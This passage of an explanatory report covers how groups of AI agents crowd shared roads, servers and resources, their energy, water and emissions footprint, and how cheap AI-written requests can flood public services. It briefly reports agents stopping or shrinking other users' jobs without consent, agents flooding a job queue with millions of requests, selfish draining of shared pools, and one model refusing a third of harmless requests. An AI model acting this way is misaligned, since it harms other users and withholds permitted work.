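Over the rounds, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents present, the average person spent 16 minutes less on the road than under an even split, while the average agent spent 20 minutes more. The group lost an average of 11 minutes per driver, but the loss fell on the drivers who had delegated the choice to agents. People could gain only because there was an empty road to take, and diners who share a single booking page with the same agents have no such alternative.

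The comparison between people and agents is not exact, because the sessions took place at different times and the people earned a bonus for short trips.

### A recovered server

Accurate news can cause crowding too. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one computing job each and a choice of two servers. Server B could always process two jobs per round. Server A was down at first, then recovered and could process six. The status report was two rounds out of date, so it still listed A as down after the recovery.

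The agents first had to discover that A was working again. In one version of the test, agents running on GPT-6 Luna missed 61% of their deadlines with the basic instructions and 7% when the researchers added a 69-word note explaining that A might recover.

The next test began with nine unfinished jobs and one round left. Server A could finish six jobs and server B could finish two. Every agent saw a record showing that A had just completed a job. With four of the five models, all or nearly all of the agents chose A, which finished six jobs while B stood idle. With the fifth model, a version of Gemini, the agents tended to choose B and finished an average of 4.9 jobs. If each agent had independently chosen A with a probability of 0.74, the group would have finished 7.4 jobs on average.

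Here too, an agent would have gained by choosing differently from the others. When every agent chose A, each request had a six in nine chance of success, whereas a lone request to B was certain to succeed. The agents did not know how many rivals they had, but telling them made no consistent difference in the two models tested.

What helped on some models was a private random number, which came with no instruction about what to do with it:

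| Average jobs finished | No number | Same number for all nine agents | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.0 | 5.1 | 7.25 |
| Gemini | 5.0 | 5.5 | 7.25 |

On Sol, agents with the same number sent 160 of their 216 requests to A, and agents with different numbers sent 158. Total demand for each server was nearly the same in both cases, so the gain came from spreading that demand better within each group. Agents on Haiku and Luna almost entirely ignored the number, and those on Claude Opus 5.5 refused a third of the requests that contained one. Haiku's agents spread out only when given a rule specifying which numbers should go to which server.

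Sending every job to A first was also harmless when only six jobs remained or when the agents had one more round to retry. Identical choices do damage only when they send a resource more work than it can handle in the time available.

The value of different inputs has a mathematical basis. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove a limit for *N* agents that must each take a different one of *K* items without communicating. If all the agents draw from the same probabilities, their chance of succeeding in one attempt is at most

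**(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)**

For five agents and five free restaurant tables, that is 3.8%. The agents can raise the chance only if something distinguishes them.

Giving agents different labels is not enough to keep them from choosing the same target. Yuan and colleagues called one agent Leader and the other Follower and had them collect eight balls between them. With randomness turned off, the pair never finished, because both kept reaching for the same ball. Asking each agent to predict the other's move did not solve the problem either. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time when the agents needed to choose the same target, but only about 30% of the time when they needed to choose different ones. Across the full set of tests, the success rate rose from 71.1% to 99.6% when the researchers told each agent to decide how the whole team should divide the task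 and then take the part that went with its own label. Agents visiting a booking page have no such labels unless the site or their developers issue them.

### Seven small models and a coin

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied groups of seven very small language models that repeatedly chose whether to use a shared resource or hold back. The resource overloaded whenever more than *C* agents tried to use it at once. Choosing at random is a demanding baseline for this kind of task when the probability of using the resource is set correctly.

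The more sophisticated groups mixed different models, learned from experience and, in one version, formed factions. They overloaded the resource more often than the simplest group when the capacity *C* was below about half the number of agents, and less often when it was above half. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give the cars identical cheap software, but that with five stations it should invest in varied models that learn.

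The simplest group is the weak point. Johnson's main comparison labels it as identical language models, but according to the methods section each member just tosses a coin that has a *C*/7 chance of telling it to try. This coin is already set to match the capacity, whereas the agents in the other groups know neither the capacity nor how many rivals they have. A fairer yardstick for them is a coin that comes up heads half the time. The chance of an overload with each coin is easy to calculate:

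| Capacity for seven agents | Coin set to match the capacity | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The columns cross between capacities of three and four, about half the population, which is also where Johnson's curves cross. The reversal therefore doesn't require any intelligence. A group whose members try about half the time will usually overload a scarce resource and seldom overload a plentiful one. Johnson's set-up pushes agents towards that rate because they start out evenly split between following their model's forecast and doing the opposite. At a capacity of one, the most sophisticated group overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time, close to the 94% expected if each agent flipped a fair coin.

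Agents also lose out when too few of them try to use the resource. If it can serve six agents and only three or four try, it doesn't overload, but a third to half of its capacity goes unused.

A comparison between two of the groups that did run on models is more informative. When the capacity was two, factions cut overloads by 11.9 percentage points because opposing factions stopped the whole group from moving together. When capacity was plentiful, factions made overloads more common. Johnson found the same pattern with 15 agents. But separate code created the factions, and the models only predicted the next number in a list. Johnson argues that cheap devices without an internet connection would run models of this size, but the results are still weak evidence about agents that can reason about a shortage.

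### One agent each, or one for everybody

The agents in all these experiments could not message one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents that could. In 77 scenarios, it compared a single agent that served every user, called the coordinator, with a team of agents that each served one user.

In one set of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for running jobs on an AI model, and the budget was too small for all the jobs. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible result:

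| Model | One coordinator | Team with messages | Team without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Much of the teams' poor result came from agents that did nothing, rather than from agents overusing the shared budget in a tragedy of the commons. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Teams also scored lower when they started late or spent money on jobs they never finished.

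No agent had taken charge of deciding which jobs mattered most. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank the work by value, Claude teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. Teams of sixteen also improved but did not outperform it.

Agents running on the GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while agents on Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs without it, so a higher total score could hide direct harm to particular users.

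Failures in the other settings were also mostly failures of coordination. In a fully booked clinic, agents for urgent patients had to move a routine appointment to make room. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70% of cases and the coordinator in 85%. The agents often had the information they needed but still booked the patient for a later day. Telling the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on what other callers reported, and finish booking before ending the call raised the teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, higher than the coordinator's.

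In group food orders and trip bookings, agents often checked out too early. One user in each group had made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Someone almost always sent it to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view in only 47–67% of cases. The researchers then reran the Opus 5 cases that had failed. Rerunning them unchanged succeeded in 46% of cases, while blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages succeeded in 73%.

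These results measure how much worse separate agents do than a shared one. No human teams took part, so the results don't show whether agents do worse than people, and researchers who share a budget by hand may also start late and disagree about priorities. The coordinator also sees every user's request, an advantage that would be hard to reproduce among strangers.

### A flooded job queue

The experiment most like the overloaded booking page comes from Anthropic. Agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. They soon set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one job for every 20,000 requests. Even a small group of agents could cause flooding on this scale, since ten agents each sending 30 requests a second would reach 2.4 million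 in a little over two hours.

Selfishness explains the outcome better here than it did on the two roads. Agents faced no penalty for asking more often, and an agent that slowed down alone would probably have lost slots to its rivals. The agents' similarity made the problem worse, because they all found the same tactic.

Anthropic describes the experiment in only a few sentences and does not say how many agents took part or how many jobs the system could have accepted if the requests had been orderly. If it could have accepted only about 117 anyway, the flood wasted millions of requests but did not reduce the number of jobs accepted. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but expects its success to depend on the agents' instructions and on how cooperative the model is.

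### Stocks that regrow

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, an early and influential simulation of agents sharing a resource that overuse can permanently destroy. In one version, five agents fish a lake that can hold 100 tonnes of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, and the agents then see one another's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, so the group can take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely, or 10 tonnes each. If the stock falls below five tonnes, the fish never recover. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to a pasture and a polluted river.

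Most of the 15 models failed, and many of them exhausted the resource in the first month. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, sustained it for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Agents that empty the lake at once get an average of 20 tonnes each, whereas agents that each take 10 tonnes a month get 120 tonnes each over the year. Even purely selfish agents would therefore prefer a lake that lasts. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their catches. The resource lasted significantly longer when the researchers asked agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. Discussion cut overuse by 21%.

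Results from later versions appear much better. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) describes a similar game in which four agents drew money from a shared pool that doubled each round. In the main results, five of the six models, including GPT-5, kept the pool from collapsing in every run. But one of the five was GPT-4o, which had a survival rate of only 53.3% in GovSim, so better models cannot fully explain the difference.

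The rules also differed from GovSim's. In addition to what they take, Borah's agents earn a quarter of whatever stays in the pool each round. Taking another $3 earns an agent one point but reduces its earnings from the pool by three-quarters of a point, so the incentive to take more is weak. In GovSim, an agent earns nothing in the current month from a fish it leaves in the lake.

Borah then let one agent move last and take as much of the remaining pool as it liked. With GPT-5, the pool's survival rate dropped from 100% to zero, and only GPT-4o still preserved the pool in every run. Across the models, the pool collapsed sooner when the dominant agent took more of it. This looks much more like selfishness, although even the dominant agent usually ended up with less than it could have gained by holding back.

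Even copies of the same model can drain a shared resource when it is scarce. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of a model drew electricity from a shared reserve that refilled fastest when partly full. Each agent was told to keep its own power on, and the agents could not communicate. With all three models tested, the agents preserved the reserve as long as total demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 10% or 20% above that rate, they drained the reserve and had less power later, although they could have cut some of their demand.

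Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that agents who cared only about their own supply would still have preserved the reserve if they had given proper weight to later rounds. The loss therefore came from shortsightedness as much as from selfishness, and the agents' own users bore it.

The successful fishers and farmers Elinor Ostrom studied avoided such losses by making their own rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets five agents in a fishery do the same by writing rules as short computer programs and voting on them. A rule may punish large catches or expel a member. In the harshest version, the lake cannot feed all five. The agents readily drafted rules that would have saved the group by removing some of its members, but they almost never passed them.

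### From tens of agents to millions

Some effects in these experiments would almost disappear in a larger population. When 50 drivers choose between the two roads by coin toss, the average trip is 0.8 minutes longer than with an even split. With a million drivers, it would be only a few thousandths of a second longer, because independent choices average out, as the variance formula showed. The effect of a shared tendency to choose one road does not shrink this way, so if 96% of drivers take the same road, the average trip is about 94 minutes whether there are 50 drivers or 50 million.

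The traffic result could therefore hold at a much larger scale, but only if the agents stay as alike as they were in the game. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, had the same goal and, except in the tests that warned only some of them, read the same message. Real users have different destinations and deadlines, and their agents don't all run on the same model. The researchers did not test groups that mixed models.

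Selfish incentives also change with the size of the group. Willis and colleagues got beyond tens of agents by having three models write strategies in advance and turn them into code, which allowed groups of up to 256. Some instructions asked for a strategy that favoured the group and others for a selfish one. The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher earnings. The table shows how well the groups did after many rounds of copying, on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%):

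| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster that needs enough contributors | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a stock that regrows | 91% | 15% |

Selfish strategies took over in the larger groups. In the first game, this follows partly from the rules, which give players the same incentive as Hardin's herdsmen. The game doubles each unit a player contributes and splits the result equally among the whole group. The contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four but only 1/32 of a unit in a group of 64, so contributing is a bigger sacrifice in a larger group.

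Some of the decline occurred even without selfish instructions. With Google's model, strategies written for the good of the group managed the regrowing stock well in groups of four. In groups of 64 with no selfish players, they achieved only about half of the best possible result, so a developer who tested only four agents would have missed the problem.

These simulations leave out much that could help or hurt a real population. The agents could not communicate or rewrite their strategies, they had only two possible actions, and the users cared only about earnings. Willis and colleagues offer the results as a sign of risk, not a forecast.

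In all of these experiments, the researchers also set the number of agents and the scarcity of the resource. The results therefore concern the average effect of a decision in the total-effect identity, not how many agents people will use or how many extra requests those agents will make. The owner of the resource couldn't respond as a real company might, for example by blocking the heaviest users or renting another server.

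The share of agents in the population matters as well as their number. The average trip took 61 minutes when five of the 20 drivers were agents, about the same as in all-human groups, and 71 minutes when 15 were. A city could measure its traffic when a quarter of drivers use agents, find no harm, and still have slower roads once three-quarters do.

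## How large are the emissions and resource use behind agents' work and purchases?

The agents in those experiments did harm by crowding onto the same road or server, but carbon dioxide does harm even without crowding, so what matters is how much each task adds. When an agent books a trip, its computing uses electricity and water, and its choice of flight affects how much the user's travel emits. The emissions due to the choice of flight can be hundreds of times those from the computing, though researchers have measured the computing emissions far more carefully.

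### What a single prompt uses

The most complete measurement of ordinary chatbot use comes from Google. For *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) metered the machines that served the company's Gemini assistant in May 2025. The median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, less than a television uses in nine seconds, emitted 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, and consumed 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops.

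The AI chips used 0.14 of the 0.24 Wh, and the ordinary processors and memory beside them used 0.06. The rest went to idle machines that Google keeps ready for surges, and to cooling and power conversion. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only the chips, and only in the most efficient data centres, they got 0.10 Wh.

Published estimates often disagree because they count different equipment or describe different jobs. Bahi (2026) collected 134 estimates in *TokWatt* and adjusted them to count the same equipment. Estimates for a short chat answer still ranged from 0.03 to 3.3 Wh, mostly because the models differed in size and the older methods were crude. But the five estimates for the default version of a big commercial service, or something similar, fell between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh.

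Google's figure leaves out the user's own device, the wider internet and the training of the model. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. One more prompt doesn't add to the energy already used for training, but developers train the next model because they expect millions of people to use it, so the total for all users should include development.

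The carbon figure also depends on an accounting choice. Google subtracts the clean electricity it buys, which lowers its reported emissions rate from 345 grams per kilowatt-hour to 94. If it used the average for the grids it draws on, the figure for the same prompt would be about 0.09 grams, three times as much. The water figure covers cooling at the data centre but not the water that power stations evaporate. Elsworth and colleagues quote much higher figures from the French developer Mistral, whose life-cycle analysis put a typical answer at 45 millilitres of water and 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent.

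Google reports a median because a small share of prompts use far more energy than the rest. The median describes a typical prompt fairly well, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would understate the total, because the heavy prompts pull the average above the median. The total-effect identity therefore uses the average. Many of the heavy prompts probably come from agents.

### What an agent's task uses

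An agent may call its model dozens of times to carry out one instruction, and each time the model rereads everything that has happened so far. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather measured this in his own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026). Over eight weeks, his 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls, which processed 3.2 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. About 96% of those tokens were material the model had already processed, and only 0.4% were the agent's output.

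Hausfather estimates that all this used about 170 kilowatt-hours, or 150 Wh per prompt, about 600 times the energy of a typical chatbot prompt. The token counts come from complete logs, but the energy per token is an estimate because Anthropic does not publish it. The biggest unknown is how much energy the re-reading takes. Hausfather assumes it takes 10% as much as reading new material, because Anthropic charges 10% as much for it. Varying that figure from 1% to 25% gives 60 to 290 Wh per prompt.

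These are also the habits of one heavy user, who sometimes ran several agents at once on large data sets. His median session used about 600 Wh, while another analyst, Simon Couch, estimated 41 Wh for a median session with the same product. Bahi also lists 150 Wh as the reference value for a task delegated to an agent, but took that number from Hausfather, so it does not independently confirm the estimate.

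Booking a trip is more like browsing than programming. Krupp, Geißler and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Sustainable Web Agents*, ran five agents built on small open models through 2,350 tasks on copies of real websites, averaging 7.3 actions each. On the most efficient chip they tried, the agents used between 0.14 and 1.4 Wh per task. The agent that used the least energy stripped down each web page before passing it to the model, and it was also the most accurate. But it got only 54% of its steps right, so a successful booking would have used more energy than its average per task.

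Krupp and colleagues could not measure the energy use of an agent that ran on OpenAI's much larger GPT-4, so they estimated it. The agent appeared to feed the model an entire web page, about 94,000 tokens, before every action. They estimated that this used 5.78 Wh per action, or 42 Wh for an average task. The same method overestimated the energy use of one of the small agents by a factor of seven, but it also assumed that the chips always ran at their maximum speed, which would make the estimate too low.

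Models newer than GPT-4 need less energy for the same work, but they often reason at length before they act. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), a paper on cutting agents' emissions, uses an earlier estimate of 33.8 Wh for one long prompt to GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting. Seven such calls would use more than 230 Wh.

| Task | Energy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt (Elsworth and colleagues) | 0.24 Wh | Measured, including idle machines and cooling |
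| Message to a free chatbot (Ostrovsky) | 0.6 Wh | Estimated, including a share of development |
| Web task with a small open model (Krupp and colleagues) | 0.14–1.4 Wh | Measured, chips only |
| Web task with GPT-4 (Krupp and colleagues) | 42 Wh | Estimated, whole server and cooling |
| Prompt to a coding agent (The Climate Brink) | 150 Wh | One user's token counts, estimated energy per token |

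An agent's booking could use from about one watt-hour to a few hundred. Some of this replaces energy the user would have used anyway. A laptop draws about 50 watts, so half an hour of comparing flights by hand uses about 25 Wh. If the user can shut the laptop while an agent uses 42 Wh to do the job, the agent adds 17 Wh.

### How much data-centre electricity is due to agents?

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026). In that report, the IEA projected that they would use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity demand. By November it was projecting 1,000 TWh, with AI facilities responsible for about three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees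 $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

Most of the electricity data centres use today goes to services other than AI, such as email, video, payments and file storage. Bahi cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that data centres will use 565 TWh in 2026, with AI servers accounting for 31% of that, or about 175 TWh. The AI figure includes training, chatbots, image and video generation, and companies' internal systems as well as agents.

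Nobody has published a figure for the electricity used by agents that serve individual users, and only the companies that run them could produce one. A rough calculation suggests that their share of AI electricity use is still small. Suppose that 5 million people, slightly more than the reported users of Muse and DeepSeek's agent platform combined, each give an agent five tasks a day. Even at 150 Wh per task, the agents would use about 1.4 TWh a year, less than 1% of the electricity that goes to AI servers. Agents used for professional software development would add to this, perhaps a great deal, because a heavy day of coding can use several kilowatt-hours.

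The total for a larger population depends almost entirely on the energy used per task. If 100 million agents each did five tasks a day, they would use 27 TWh a year at 150 Wh per task, but only about 0.25 TWh at 1.4 Wh. With the average American electricity mix, which emits 341 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, using 27 TWh would emit about 9 million tonnes. That is 25 times the total in the earlier worked example, which assumed 2 grams per decision.

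Bahi calculates that if a billion people each delegated ten tasks a day, at 150 Wh each, they would draw an average of 63 gigawatts, about as much as all the world's data centres in 2026. Bahi offers this as an illustration of scale, and it extrapolates from one person's coding habits.

It also assumes that the energy per task stays the same, which is unlikely. The IEA reports that the energy used for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, and Google reported a 33-fold drop for its median prompt between May 2024 and May 2025. Replacing every conventional web search with a simple AI query would use less than 4 TWh a year. Yet the electricity used by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, because more people used AI and gave it more demanding tasks. Agents' tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer, so a shift from chatbots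 to agents could cancel several years of efficiency gains.

### Local grids and water

A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever a data centre emits it, but strain on a power grid or a river depends on the location. Each added unit of demand also does more harm as spare capacity shrinks. According to Asianet Newsable's account of the IEA's November projections, planned data centres far exceed what the grid can now support in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland. Many of those projects will never be built. AI data centres also need batteries to smooth their load, which, according to the IEA, can repeatedly swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second.

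Observers disagree about how data centres affect electricity bills. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern United States were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and Ostrovsky reports that an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise to new data centres. Others blame poor forecasts by the grid operator, and point out that prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many data centres. Between 2020 and 2025, prices in states with many data centres often rose less than the national average. A large new customer can help pay for existing power lines, but can also force a utility to build more. If other customers pay for that construction, data centres are passing on a real cost. If prices rise only because electricity is scarce, part of what households lose goes to power stations.

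Air pollution is a more direct harm. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, spiked in parts of Memphis after the AI company xAI installed gas turbines to power a data centre there, according to an analysis that Ostrovsky cites. But xAI used that site to train a model, so the harm to neighbours came from AI development, and it would be a stretch to attribute it to agents doing everyday tasks for users.

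Google's data centres consume an average of 1.15 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing. At that rate, servers drawing a steady 100 megawatts would consume 2.8 million litres a day, roughly as much as 2,400 American homes use. That would barely affect the supply of a city on a large river, but a dry town in August might have to restrict other users. Elsworth and colleagues say that Google's new data centres in places with severe water stress will normally use air cooling. This protects the local supply but uses more electricity, since Google cools with water partly to save energy.

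An agent's 150 Wh task would consume about a sixth of a litre of water at Google's average rate. Neither the user nor the agent usually has information about which data centre will do the work, so neither can tell whether that water comes from a full reservoir or a failing aquifer. The operator has this information and could move flexible work elsewhere.

### Memory shortages

AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and the IEA expects a shortage of it to last until at least the end of 2027. Factories that make memory for AI servers have less capacity to make it for phones and computers. Supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity, according to a forecast by the market researcher IDC, covered in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects the average smartphone to cost 29%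 more in 2026 than in 2025, and sales of phones priced under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

This is mainly a pecuniary externality, since memory makers gain much of what phone buyers lose. But the loss is still serious for people who can no longer afford a phone, and the memory makers' profits don't compensate them.

Agents may account for more of the memory shortage than their share of users suggests. A model that keeps rereading a long record of its work has to hold that record in memory, and 96% of the tokens in Hausfather's logs were reread in this way. But orders for memory aren't broken down by use among agents, chatbots and training, so there is no sound way to estimate how much agents add to a phone's price.

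### What models choose when one option is greener

There is less evidence on the total emissions and resource use from agents' purchases than from their work. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues gave 100 Americans and six models a choice of four return flights from New York to Los Angeles. The greenest flight emitted 410 kilograms of carbon dioxide and cost more than the cheapest, which emitted 450. People chose the greenest flight 28% of the time. Meta's Llama 3 and Anthropic's Claude chose it about half the time, two other models never chose it, and the remaining two chose it at most 17% of the time.

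All six models therefore differed from people, but switching from people to agents would have cut emissions with some models and raised them with others. The models also did not always choose the lower price. All six always paid $15 instead of $12.50 for batteries from a shop that did not sell customers' data, while only 70% of the people did. Yet five of the six almost never paid $50 instead of $45 for a fruit basket from a farmers' market, which 76% of the people chose.

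The experiment has several weaknesses as a guide to real bookings. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and they picked a letter from a list instead of searching a website. Changing the order of the options changed their answers substantially, although none of the orders tested made their answers resemble people's. The human participants weren't spending their own money, and some may have guessed that the test was about the environment.

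The greener flight was also an expensive way to cut emissions. Arunasalam and colleagues tested it at several prices, two of which were $20 and $40 more than the cheapest flight. Paying that much to avoid 40 kilograms of emissions comes to $500 or $1,000 a tonne, many times the price of an allowance in the EU's emissions trading system. A user who cares about the climate could reasonably tell an agent to take the cheaper flight and spend the difference on something that cuts emissions more.

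Newer models often give greener answers than people do. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) put questions from a German survey of environmental attitudes to 31 models. Nineteen scored above the average German on both environmental concern and environmental beliefs, and four scored below on both. Most differences were modest, with 22 models scoring within the range that covers about two-thirds of Germans. The models also recommended changes in heating, travel and diet that could cut a person's emissions by anywhere from less than one tonne to about five tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year.

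The models' advice depended partly on who seemed to be asking. When the researchers tested three models with a line such as "I am a CFO", the models' attitudes shifted towards those they associated with such a person. An agent that knows its user well might therefore reinforce the user's existing habits, good or bad.

A model that recommends a greener life would also not necessarily pay much more for greener products. Kunkel and colleagues asked the models what emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide costs society and what it should cost the emitter, and most answers were between €50 and €200. At €200 a tonne, the 40-kilogram difference in emissions between the two flights is worth €8, so a model that applied its own valuation consistently would refuse to pay $20 more for the greener flight. It would choose the greener option only when the premium was small, so the emissions it avoids depend heavily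 on how often real websites offer a greener option at nearly the same price.

### How agents shop, and where demand goes

Shopping experiments show that agents can respond strongly to what is on the page. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had agents running on 17 models compare two similar products in an imitation online shop and put one in the basket. The researchers varied the prices, customer ratings and product order, and sometimes added a persuasive line such as "This product is a best seller!". Thirty people also faced the same kinds of choice.

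A lower price changed people's choices by 9.4 percentage points, and a higher rating by 5 points. Agents often reacted to such cues three to ten times as strongly as people did, and the largest effects on agents exceeded 90 points. In the main experiment, the agents knew nothing about what their users wanted, so a real user's instructions might weaken these reactions.

The experiments did not include emissions among the cues. If agents overweight price in the same way when they book travel, they will book more cheap flights with stops, which usually burn more fuel. But websites could also show agents each option's emissions, and an agent that overreacts to a "best seller" label might overreact to a "lowest emissions" label too. The experiments don't show whether either effect would occur, but the second would be easy to test.

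Agents that react strongly to the same cues can also push demand towards a few products. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) cites a study by Allouah and colleagues that found shopping agents can concentrate demand on a few "modal" products, and that a model update can shift market shares substantially. The agents in the freight simulation described earlier similarly crowded onto a favourite carrier. Reusens and colleagues expect agents to vary more when they know their users' tastes, so these results probably overstate how concentrated a mature market would be.

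Concentration matters most when agents send people to the same place, because a small beach, for example, cannot expand to meet demand. If every agent picks the same kettle, its maker can build more, and rival makers' losses are largely a transfer. Suppose that a million travellers spread themselves evenly over 100 towns, and that the harm from crowding in each town grows with the square of its visitors. If agents send a fifth of the travellers to one town and spread the rest evenly over the others, the total harm is more than four times as large, with no extra trips. The experiments involved products and carriers rather than destinations, so this calculation illustrates the possible harm and is not a forecast.

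### One trip: the computing and the flight

The table below compares the figures for computing and for flights. The computing column uses the average American grid, and the flights are the two from New York to Los Angeles.

| Source of emissions | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|
| Agent's computing at 42 Wh | 14 grams |
| Agent's computing at 150 Wh | 51 grams |
| Difference between the two flights | 40,000 grams |
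| The greener flight itself | 410,000 grams |

Even if an agent uses 150 Wh, the difference in emissions between the flights is almost 800 times the emissions from the computing. The agent would have to use 117 kWh, more than five weeks of Hausfather's heavy coding, to emit as much as that difference. Uncertainty about energy per task therefore hardly affects the comparison. A developer who wanted to reduce the emissions from agents' travel bookings should look first at how the agents rank flights.

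Suppose, as an illustration, that agents make 10 million such bookings a year, and that the share choosing the greener flight is one percentage point lower than if people had booked for themselves. Then 100,000 more travellers take the higher-emission flight, which adds 4,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At 150 Wh per booking, the computing for all 10 million emits about 510 tonnes, the same amount that would be added if one booking in 780 shifted to the higher-emission flight.

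The 2024 models' choices show that agents could raise or lower emissions. If the share of lower-emission flights fell from the 28% that people chose to zero, emissions would rise by 112,000 tonnes, and if it rose to 50%, they would fall by 88,000 tonnes. These figures are not forecasts for current agents, whose users can also ask for the greenest flight.

Extra trips would outweigh all of this. If easier booking led to one more return flight for every hundred bookings, the 100,000 additional flights would emit 45,000 tonnes at 450 kilograms each, 11 times as much as the one-point shift. Experiments that test which flight a model chooses can't detect this effect, because they begin after the user has decided to travel.

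The flight figures are averages per passenger, and a plane with one empty seat burns almost as much fuel as a full one. As in Kagan's chicken example, a single booking usually changes nothing but occasionally helps persuade an airline to add or drop a service. A lasting shift of 100,000 passengers is much more likely to change schedules, so the average is a better guide to their combined effect than to any one traveller's. The figures also leave out vapour trails and other effects of flying at altitude, which Hausfather estimates would add at least 50%.

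## What happens to public services and shared websites when asking becomes nearly free?

Writing a letter of complaint used to take an evening and some knowledge of the rules, which kept the number of letters down. AI does most of the sender's work, but the person who reads each letter has as much to do as before. This can cause flooding, a surge of requests to a service because AI has made asking easy.

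Suppose that a successful complaint is worth £200 to the person who sends it. Someone who thinks only of the money will send it if

**chance of success × value of success > cost of sending**

A complaint with a 5% chance of winning £200 is worth £10 on average. That is too little to justify an evening's work, but easily enough to justify two minutes with a chatbot. If an official needs two hours to answer it, the public body spends £60 so that the sender can expect to gain £10. But the chatbot also helps someone who reads English poorly and has never managed to write to the council, and whose complaint has a 90% chance of success and so is worth £180.

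Loosemore (2026), in *The end to governing in prose*, argues that most British public services rest on the assumption that a claim takes effort to write, and that the effort is a rough sign of sincerity and need. Loosemore thinks this was often false even before AI. Once a convincing claim takes no effort to produce, officials have little way of telling whom to believe.

A go-kart track in Sydney shows how quickly submissions to a council can increase. *Building the Canals Before the Flood* (Scully and Henderson, 2026) reports that until May 2026, the City of Sydney had never received more than 800 submissions on one development application. Then the track's operators, whose lease was under threat, appealed for help on social media, and supporters using AI sent 3,682. The operators boasted that the submissions ran to 345,000 words and would take council staff 45 days to read. The submissions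 averaged only 94 words, and one person could read them all in about four working days. The work would take 45 days only if an official also spent about five minutes logging and checking each submission.

### A queue near its limit

Suppose one official can decide an average of ten appeals a week, and appeals arrive at random. If *x* appeals arrive each week, an appeal takes an average of 1/(10 − *x*) weeks, by the queue formula used earlier for a web server.

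| Appeals arriving per week | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 8 | Half a week |
| 9 | 1 week |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks |
| 9.8 | 5 weeks |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks |

An increase from 9 appeals a week to 9.8, less than 9%, makes everyone wait five times as long. Waits can grow this much without anyone asking 30 times a second, as the agents in Anthropic's job queue did.

Longer appeals cause delays just as more appeals do. If 9 still arrive each week but each takes 10% longer to read, the official can decide only about 9.1 a week, and the average time to a decision rises from 1 week to 11. Limiting how many appeals each person may send would not prevent this.

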